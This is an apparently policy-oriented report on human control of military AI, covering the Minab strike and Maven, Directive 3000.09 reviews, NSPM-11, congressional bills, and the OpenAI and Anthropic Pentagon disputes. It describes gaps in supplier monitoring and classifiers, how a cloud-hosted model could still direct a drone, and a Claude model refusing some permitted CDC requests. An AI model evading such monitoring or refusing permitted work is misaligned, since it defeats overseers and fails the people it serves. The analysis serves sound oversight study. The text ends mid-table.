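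More time during planning might still have helped. Officials said the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. With another week, commanders might have acted on the database warnings instead of bypassing them. US doctrine also offers an optional vetting step, in which officials review new images and disagreements about what a target is. It is unclear whether Centcom used this step before the strike, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the UN mission found that US forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, planners may have feared that he would leave while they checked.

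Hegseth had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. At 20 minutes per target, ten people working 12-hour days could review 360 targets a day, while one person could review 36. Officials said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had left the team out of planning. It is uncertain whether the team would have caught the mistake, but it would have mapped the civilians nearby, which the other reviewers may not have done.

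Keeping a long target list up to date is slow. When US relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there. Software could shorten this work by comparing each record with recent images and public maps. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets for review, checking those for 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list. Reviewers would still need to sample the other 950, because a school missing from the maps might not trigger a flag.

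Palantir has reportedly added something similar to Maven since the strike, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Software that helps a force strike faster could therefore also make its old records less dangerous, if someone asks for that feature. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features.

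Another proposal is to build human choices into the software before it recommends anything. *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense by two National Defense University researchers, argues that a final veto comes too late because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. It proposes translating a commander's intentions into constraints that apply throughout. These constraints could prevent some bad recommendations, but a rule against striking schools would not protect a school that the database lists as a naval base.

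Checks after a strike matter too, because the same fault may affect other records. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that nobody had ordered the usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike by early July, while US forces were still attacking Iran. Sources said Centcom had allowed only a handful of officers to read the investigators' interviews. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review, but officers without access to the interviews could not learn from them when choosing the next targets.

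### Human control over software that only advises

Diplomats have mostly discussed human control for weapons that can attack by themselves. Amoroso and colleagues want human control to cover decision-support systems too. They argue that people have three roles in the use of force: to catch failures, to be accountable, and to act as moral agents. Catching failures is the most important role when software gives advice. They argue that giving a person the final decision does not fill this role if that person has no time to verify a recommendation or expects punishment for rejecting it.

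The proposed standard requires decision-makers to be able to assess whether the software has perceived the world correctly, form a considered judgement of its recommendations, estimate the effects of an attack, and filter the advice they receive. An approval step that met only the last requirement would let someone reject a recommendation without giving them any basis for doing so.

To put this into practice, Amoroso and colleagues recommend displays and procedures that slow people down at high-stakes decisions and warn them when they may be relying too much on the machine. Commanders would also have to specify who is responsible for what, from design to use. Training would teach operators to question the software as well as operate it. They would prefer a treaty that requires all this, but because the prospects for arms control are poor, they suggest using national doctrine and military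 manuals instead.

The Minab strike exposes a gap in their standard, which requires people to assess what the AI has perceived. If the officials are right, the wrong label was in the database before any AI used it, so an operator could have confirmed that Maven had read the record correctly and still approved an attack on a school. The standard should therefore also cover the records the software uses. For example, the system could show when someone last compared a target with a new image, and block approval if that was more than 30 days ago.

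Such a rule would be hard to apply to a missile launcher that moves every hour, and Amoroso and colleagues themselves warn that checking an AI's output can use up the time the AI saved. That is a serious problem when missiles may be minutes away, but much less so for a building that has stood in the same place for years, where checking mainly delays the strike.

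## Which official approvals stand between an autonomous weapon and the battlefield?

An armed drone that can select its own targets may need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before full development begins, and again before fielding. This requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive does not apply to Maven, whatever part Maven played in the Minab strike, because Maven only gives advice and is not a weapon. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones.

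### Two weapons in the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need this senior review. It amounts to four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or does the military intend to use it only against targets that an operator has selected?
2. Does it defend a crewed vehicle or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at equipment, under an operator who can stop it?
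3. Does it defend drones or uncrewed vessels, again firing only at equipment under supervision?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

One yes is enough to skip the senior review. A weapon that gets four noes has to go through it.

One example is a gun on a crewed warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. Assuming it has no earlier approval, the answer to the first question is no, because the gun picks its own targets once someone switches it on. The answer to the second is yes, so it needs only the ordinary approvals for buying and fielding a weapon. If the navy moved the gun ashore and set it to fire at people approaching a fence, it would lose the exemption, which covers only weapons aimed at equipment.

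The attack drone from the earlier examples has one mode in which the operator picks each truck and another in which the drone attacks any missile launcher it finds in the valley. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous, so the first exemption does not apply. The drone has no defensive role, which rules out the second and third exemptions, and its warhead rules out the fourth, so it needs senior review.

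The answer to the first question depends on what the military intends, which leaves some room for argument. If the drone's software can select targets but the programme's managers plan to use only the operator-controlled mode, they might conclude that the drone is exempt. The directive calls for a written record of that decision before development and again before fielding, but does not require the three senior officials to check it. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

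The second exemption probably covers a Patriot battery that fires automatically under supervision to protect a base, even though the equipment it targets could include aircraft. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, but a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003 because its software mistook the aircraft for a missile.

### Six approvals from four people

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The table lists the main questions they consider at each stage.

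| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Does the design allow "appropriate levels" of it? | Have displays, training and doctrine been shown to allow it? |
| Failures | Does the design make them less likely and less harmful? | Are the safeguards in place, and will someone monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use? |
| Testing | Are there plans for realistic tests? | What did the tests find, including against enemy countermeasures? |
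| Correcting faults | No separate question | Can engineers reprogram the weapon quickly enough? |
| Law | Is a preliminary legal review complete? | Is the full legal review complete? |

The first review takes place before formal development, which starts only after engineers have completed a preliminary design. It could stop a bad idea before the military spends most of the money, but the programme may already have prototypes and supporters by then. The second review, before fielding, applies to a prototype that the military wants to use in real operations, but not to tests, exercises or experiments, which the directive does not count as fielding.

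Two officials sign both times and one working group supports everyone who signs, so the six approvals are not fully independent checks. The group's members come from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff. Their range of expertise could expose problems that a single office would miss, but the three officials who sign each time could still all be relying on the same test report.

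Much therefore depends on testing, which the directive requires even for weapons that skip senior review. Testers must use realistic conditions, assume the enemy will adapt, and look for behaviour the designers did not expect. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for operational tests and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them.

Software updates can require new tests. Suppose the drone can search, track, attack or return, and must always track a vehicle before attacking it. An update that let it go straight from searching to attacking would change the allowed order of actions without adding any new action. Under the directive, such a change may require testers to repeat operational tests of the whole weapon.

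A weapon must also go back for senior review after a large enough change. The directive lists changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. Moving the drone from forests to deserts could qualify, but only if the new conditions differ "substantially" from those the officials approved, and the directive does not define that term.

### An intended time and area

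The directive requires designers to build weapons that complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get more input from an operator. For example, a commander might send the drone over a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes. If it has found no launcher when the time runs out, it must stop or contact an operator, and stopping is the only option if the enemy has jammed its radio.

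A simple calculation shows how much the time limit can matter. Suppose each civilian truck that crosses the area has the same chance, *q*, of looking like a launcher to the software, and that the drone attacks whenever this happens. If *n* trucks cross, the chance of at least one wrong attack is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With six trucks an hour and one mistake per 200 trucks, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% for a 20-minute search and 30% for a 12-hour one.

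The limit is even more useful when testers have underestimated the software's error rate. If the software mistakes one in ten desert trucks for a target, the chance of a wrong attack is almost 100% over 12 hours but only 19% over 20 minutes. A limit on time or area reduces the number of civilians the drone can encounter, even if nobody knows its true error rate.

However, the directive sets no maximum on the area or time a commander can choose. A commander could intend a drone to search a whole province for a whole day, and a drone that stayed within those limits would comply. The rule limits how long the weapon can act but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum time to decide, as the five-second proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would.

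### Does the review restrain anyone?

The Pentagon publishes little about which weapons senior officials have reviewed or how many they have refused. Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a rate of zero could mean that officials approve anything or that programme managers fix or abandon poor designs before submitting them.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) says the directive restrains autonomous weapons through rigorous procedures that keep them within geographic limits, allow people to stop them and make them harder for an enemy to manipulate. The exemptions could also discourage autonomy indirectly, because a programme manager who does not need the self-targeting mode can avoid two senior reviews by leaving it out.

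The directive's text also supports reading it mainly as a guide to gaining approval. It bans no category of weapon and lists what the officials will look for. The working group can advise a programme on whether it needs review and how to deal with likely problems. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

Helping programmes pass would do no harm if passing required making the weapon safer. Some criteria seem hard to meet on paper alone, such as the requirement that engineers demonstrate they can reprogram the weapon quickly. But the directive's best-known requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It does not require an operator to approve each attack, and two officials could disagree about whether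 the same drone meets it.

The waiver is the clearest weakness. In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. One request and one signature can then replace six approvals. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require officials to complete the review afterwards. Forces at war sometimes need a weapon quickly, and a long review can lead to deaths. An automatic expiry after, say, 90 days would still let them get it in time without making the exception permanent.

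The best recent evidence about how the Pentagon follows its own AI rules is indirect. The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 survey of ten AI projects included some decision tools as well as weapons, and did not cover the senior review. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, as careful teams should. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ. Some projects were still at an early stage, and the 2021 memo setting out the tenets is not binding.

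The survey also found that the division that helps teach staff about responsible AI was short of people. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and programmes will find that harder if few people can explain what the principles mean for a particular design.

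### Britain and China

British policy is less specific than the American directive about who must approve an autonomous weapon, and when. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. The policy could therefore permit the drone to choose a launcher by itself if a commander had restricted its search narrowly enough. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for how each part of the ministry uses AI.

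China's best-known public rule is a definition in its 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one with a working off switch would not qualify. The paper also says that acceptable weapons remain under human control and that people can suspend them at any time. That is stricter than the American directive in one respect, since people could not suspend a drone that had lost its radio link. But the paper is a diplomatic position and does not explain which Chinese officials would check a weapon or what tests it would have to pass.

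### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum could lead to either looser or stricter rules. It directs national-security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test their AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable and controllable. It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor what it does and take corrective action as needed. That definition might cover a supervisor who can stop a drone, or an engineer who corrects its software after a bad attack. The memorandum does not mention approval before each strike. It also directs agencies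 to stop suppliers from disabling AI that the military depends on, which could affect whether a company can enforce limits on how its models are used.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), suggested that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. Other Pentagon documents also suggest such a change. The targeting doctrine approved in April says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

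The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive. This could be useful, because the 2023 text predates much of the software it now governs. But a programme would be harder to plan if the requirements changed between its first and second approvals, and each review would be a new opportunity to remove a step.

Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the order, worried about friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also warned that if an American weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. This would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident deliberately, by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego gave no example of an enemy doing this, and asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility. A rushed review could easily miss this risk, and losing access to an airfield would reduce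 the benefit of fielding a weapon early.

Pressure for speed also affects the ordinary approvals, which are the main ones left for weapons exempt from senior review. A supervised gun defending a staffed base against drones would normally be exempt. Under the Pentagon's 2026 counter-drone memorandum, an official who refuses a request to use such a system must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. If the official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the defense secretary's office. The announcement describes no similar duty to justify an approval.

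Requiring reasons for a refusal can expose officials who block useful equipment out of habit. It can also make approval the easier choice for an official who is unsure, much as fear of blame may discourage targeting staff from overriding the machine. The Pentagon could reduce this pressure by asking for a short written justification for approvals as well as refusals. The memorandum permits conditional or temporary approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable, and these may suit urgent requests better than permanent approval.

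### Putting the review into law

A defense secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act for fiscal 2027 that would write the existing review process into law. Liang reports that the bill would also specify testing criteria, require records of how weapons select targets, and bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. Officials could still run a lax review, but they could not abolish the review without Congress's approval.

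The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft includes substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which describes such a repository in detail and would model it on aviation safety reporting. Under the bill, staff would have to report any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

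That last requirement could supply some of the missing evidence about human checks. Suppose the repository recorded 100 wrong target selections in a year, of which operators stopped 90. Analysts could compare that 90% rate across weapons, or between weapons that went through senior review and those that were exempt. The operators' true rate would probably be lower, because some wrong attacks would go unnoticed and unrecorded. Units might also hide near misses if they expected punishment. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns about a weapon's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal.

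Kelly's bill goes further on approval by requiring the director of operational test and evaluation to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fields it. An independent team would first try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and testers would repeat their tests after significant software updates. This would give the final say to an official whose job is testing. But many of the bill's design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and some, including the ability to intervene, apply only when appropriate to the system's design. Programme managers could therefore argue that the ability to intervene was inappropriate for a weapon's design, even where it was most needed.

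The testing office may also lack the capacity to assess these weapons properly. Liang reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its 2026 budget request, while the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against real adversaries. If the office could properly assess 12 weapons a year today and its capacity fell by the same proportion as its budget, it could assess only four. The other eight would have to wait or receive a quicker check.

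The House committee's bill takes a lighter approach to weapons but also covers other military AI. Section 1513 would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09. According to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), those policies would also have to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. That seems to include Maven. The Pentagon would still decide what the rules should be, but targeting software could no longer avoid the directive entirely.

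Neither version had become law by early December. The House passed its bill by four votes in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise, and *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* (Common Dreams) reported that party leaders were considering combining it with a government funding bill. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final act before 3 January 2027. The proposal could still return, because Jack Reed, the Democrat who co-wrote much of the Senate language, is in line to chair the Senate committee in the next Congress.

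### A command that wants weapons quickly

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Its mission is to rapidly build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

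Congress may have only partial control over whether the new combatant command is created. Vincent writes that creating one requires authorisation in law. But the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can do so under existing powers and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with US Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and special budget and buying powers may need legislation. According to the November memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate whatever authority is already available. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the Pentagon may need to rely on that option.

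A single command could improve the approvals by keeping one set of test records, spotting when the same recognition fault appears in an army drone and a navy boat, and training operators to one standard. At present, what one service learns may not reach the others.

Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational tests. This is dangerous because the organisation responsible for getting drones to units quickly would also run tests that could delay them. Its testers might know the weapons better than anyone else, but their commander would have a deadline to meet. If Congress also adopted Kelly's certification rule, the command could run the tests while the Pentagon's test director decided whether the weapon had passed. For this to work, the director's staff would need to see the raw data and run their own trials, such as a desert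 trial that the command had left off its schedule.

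## Can technical barriers keep an AI model away from weapons?

An official approval works only if people follow the rules, and one senior official can waive the Pentagon's most demanding ones. A technical barrier can work even when people ignore or waive the rules. For example, an AI model that runs only on a distant server cannot steer a drone whose radio the enemy has jammed. But this would not stop the model from picking the drone's target an hour before launch.

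### What each barrier prevents

| Barrier | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs only in a data centre | Hidden use, if someone watches the server | The model's answers travel on to a weapon |
| No copy on edge devices | A weapon using the model without a link | The army loads a different model |
| Separate networks | The model sending commands straight to a weapon | A person carries a wrong answer across |
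| Physical arming switch | Software arming the warhead by itself | A wrong attack after someone closes the switch |
| Area and time limits | Attacks outside the intended place or period | A wrong attack inside the limits |
| Safe behaviour when the link fails | Attacks that nobody can call off | An enemy stops the weapon by jamming it |

A data centre is a useful place for a check because every request has to reach the server. Whoever runs the server can record the request, refuse it or cut the user off. If the army runs the server itself, the company that built the model may have none of these powers.

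An arming switch disconnects a drone's computer from its warhead until someone closes the switch by hand. No software fault can close it. But the crew normally closes it before launch, so it protects people at the depot much better than it protects a farmer whose truck the drone mistakes for a missile launcher.

Limits on area and time can apply after launch, but engineers often build them in software. Software that keeps a drone inside a map boundary needs the drone's position, which an enemy can falsify with fake navigation signals. A battery that lasts only 20 minutes is a cruder limit, but it is harder to defeat because the drone cannot keep searching without power.

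If drones return, land or disarm whenever the link fails, an enemy with a jammer can defeat every drone in the area. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift when they lose it. Heavy jamming therefore gives an army its best reason to put more capable software on board, where a remote supplier cannot supervise it. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defense act would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and a way to stop the weapon. Neither would let an operator reach a drone that had lost its radio link.

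### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide AI models for the classified networks of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI restated these limits in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

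OpenAI relies on several layers of protection. Its models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices. The company runs its own safeguards in the cloud, including programs called classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the military, and a contract restricts what the military may do.

The contract wording is weaker than the company's summary. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and forbids the military to let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to approve each attack, so that clause would not forbid OpenAI's model from directing a drone unless another rule required human control of the drone.

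OpenAI says the contract applies today's laws and policies even if they change, so a looser directive would not loosen its terms. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing but refers to law and policy without a date in the sentence about human control. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the military broke the terms.

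The cleared staff could notice misuse that a classifier missed, but they could not read everything. Suppose the military sends 100,000 requests a day and ten people each spend eight hours reading them, at a minute per request. They would read 4,800, less than 5%, and would depend on the classifiers to choose which ones. Staff also have other work to do. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes July 2025 contracts under which OpenAI and three competitors agreed to build military prototypes for uses that included "warfighting". An engineer whose job is to make a tool useful to a unit may be well placed to spot a problem but reluctant to stop the work.

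Another possible safeguard is the model's refusal to carry out certain requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Pentagon contract document released through a lawsuit included a request for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Refusals also have drawbacks. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

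### From the data centre to the drone

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on an edge device. That is true of a weapon that must recognise targets after losing its connection, but one that stays connected could use a model thousands of miles away.

The attack drone could send a photograph of the farmer's truck to a data centre, and three seconds later the remote model could return the label "launcher" and a set of coordinates. A simple autopilot would then fly the drone to those coordinates and set off the warhead. The drone would carry no AI model, yet nobody would have approved the target. The delay might ruin an attack on a speeding car, but it hardly matters when the truck is parked.

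Cloud-only deployment gives OpenAI a chance to keep its model away from weapons, but does not guarantee it. A classifier might notice a stream of pictures from a diving drone. An analyst's request would be much harder to judge, because someone who asks for a list of vehicles in a satellite image could be preparing a damage report or a list of targets. OpenAI can examine the request and the answer, but another system may decide how the answer is used. If a person then approves each strike, the model may have shaped the target list without breaking OpenAI's rule on autonomous weapons.

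CSIS proposes counting the software as part of the weapon. Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't specify what the system must be made of. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. The remote model, the network and the drone would then go through senior review together. Reviewers could test the whole chain from photograph to explosion, instead of checking only that the drone flies to the right coordinates.

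This is a sensible way to close the gap, but one version of the proposal covers far more than the other. The definition still applies only where no operator intervenes, so Maven would remain outside it as long as people approved each strike. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which could bring in Maven and perhaps software that plans fuel deliveries. Senior officials could not examine every such program with much care. CSIS also wants US forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, rather than slow it down.

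### The dispute over Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic relied on contract terms, without comparable control over the server, to keep the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms had always excluded both uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms for every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

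Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's best models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day be critical for defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. He also wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

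The Pentagon held that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a fight. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company to get an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026) defends the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Commanders have good reason to want to know before an attack whether the software will work.

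The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In his statement, Amodei listed only the two exceptions and said the military already used Claude for operational planning.

Talks failed, and in early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to exclude the company from defence systems. In August a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

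In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind it covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks could count as manipulation. The majority did not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge thought that the law was meant for hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor whose restrictions it disliked.

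On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the exclusion remains in force. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

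The California case also produced unusually clear evidence of how little control a supplier may have. Once the military or its main contractor has a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the requests, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. The company could therefore have forbidden autonomous attacks and not learned that one had taken place. Any restriction Anthropic had trained into the model would still have affected its answers. By August the government had largely backed away from its argument that Anthropic had secret access to the deployed software.

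Under OpenAI's arrangement, the supplier has more power because it runs the safeguards and can update them. This makes its limits easier to enforce but could also make the company easier to exclude, so the safeguards may last only as long as the customer tolerates them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under the appeals court's reading, the government could designate a supplier merely because it can cut off access or push updates. NSPM-11's order to stop suppliers from disabling military AI adds to the pressure. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that the ruling could discourage companies from adopting safeguards.

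Removing a model after it has spread is slow, too. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's decision to ban them completely rather than check each system, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. National Law Review notes that contractors still face difficult cases, such as when their whole workforce uses another company's software that runs Claude.

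### Copies, updates and weapons already in the field

Building 10,000 attack drones takes factories, parts and months of work, but 20 technicians who each need ten minutes per drone can copy a new program onto 10,000 existing drones in about three and a half days of continuous work. An update sent over a network might take one night.

Suppose the army bought those drones without a self-targeting mode. They already have cameras, computers and warheads, and they are already with their units, so the army could deploy the mode almost as soon as it had an update that added it. The army would already have decided to buy and field the drones, perhaps on the assumption that an operator would choose every target, so those decisions would not delay the update. The repeat tests and senior review in Directive 3000.09 would help only if the programme's managers recognised that the change was large enough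 to require them and held the update until they were complete.

Copying new software to every drone also spreads any mistakes it makes. If the software mistakes one in 200 civilian trucks for a launcher and each drone encounters one civilian truck a day, 10,000 drones would make about 50 wrong attacks a day, while a first group of 100 would make one every two days. Installing the update on a small group first, as operators of civilian systems often do, would give testers a chance to find the fault.

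Ukraine's Delta system shows how far military software can grow after soldiers start using it. According to CSIS, volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map to help troops in Donbas see what was in front of them. Developers then kept adding applications, including tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from enemy, and analyse live video with AI. Delta now helps to coordinate a force with around 400 types of drone, and it includes much of the software needed to find and assign targets.

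Even with Delta, a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Needing that many people for each drone is a strong incentive to automate more of the work, and CSIS expects software like Delta eventually to make decisions all the way from detection to strike. Automatic target recognition is already routine on Ukrainian drones. It is less clear whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded it from end to end, with Russia's V2U drone coming closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

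An army that wants a limit to survive software updates can build it into the hardware. It could build its drones without the processor that recognition software needs, so that adding a self-targeting mode would mean opening every drone. The drones would also lose useful functions, such as finding their way home by camera when satellite navigation fails. An arming key is cheaper and keeps those functions, but once the crew has turned the key, it cannot limit what the updated software attacks.

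### A human check on code that AI writes

An AI model can also affect a weapon without choosing targets, by writing the weapon's software. Even the government's exclusion of Anthropic left room for this. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers defending the designation that the California judge later set aside said a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write code for national-security systems.

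The Pentagon's September 2026 rule on human review addresses this route. It covers AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety, and developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that teams must also record the models, versions and any significant datasets they used. If engineers later found that one model repeatedly produced the same dangerous bug, these records could help them find every weapon that might contain it.

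As with strike approvals, the review helps only if the reviewer is independent of the developer who asked for the code and has enough time. Suppose an AI tool writes 5,000 lines of safety-critical code in a day and a careful reviewer can check 250 lines an hour. The review takes 20 hours, or two and a half working days, and a manager with a deadline may accept a quicker one.

Someone also has to decide which changes are safety-critical. A developer might ask an AI tool to sharpen the drone's video, and the change might seem too minor to send for special review. But sharper edges could make a stack of hay bales look more like a launch tube to the recognition software.

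Reading code is also a poor way to check a trained model, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A reviewer could correctly approve every line that loads a new recognition model onto the drone without knowing that the model misidentifies farm trucks as launchers. The instruction requires teams to check performance before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards, which could catch the fault if the checks include desert conditions.

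## Where does software act too fast for a human check?

A reviewer can spend 20 hours reading a weapon's code before anyone installs it, but for some jobs the installed software has less than a second to act. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second hits an armoured vehicle in 0.4 seconds, and a person needs about half that time just to react to a flash of light.

The table sorts four tasks by how much time each allows. The missile figures assume speeds of 900 and 300 metres a second. A patch is a software update that closes a security flaw.

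| Task | Time available | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|
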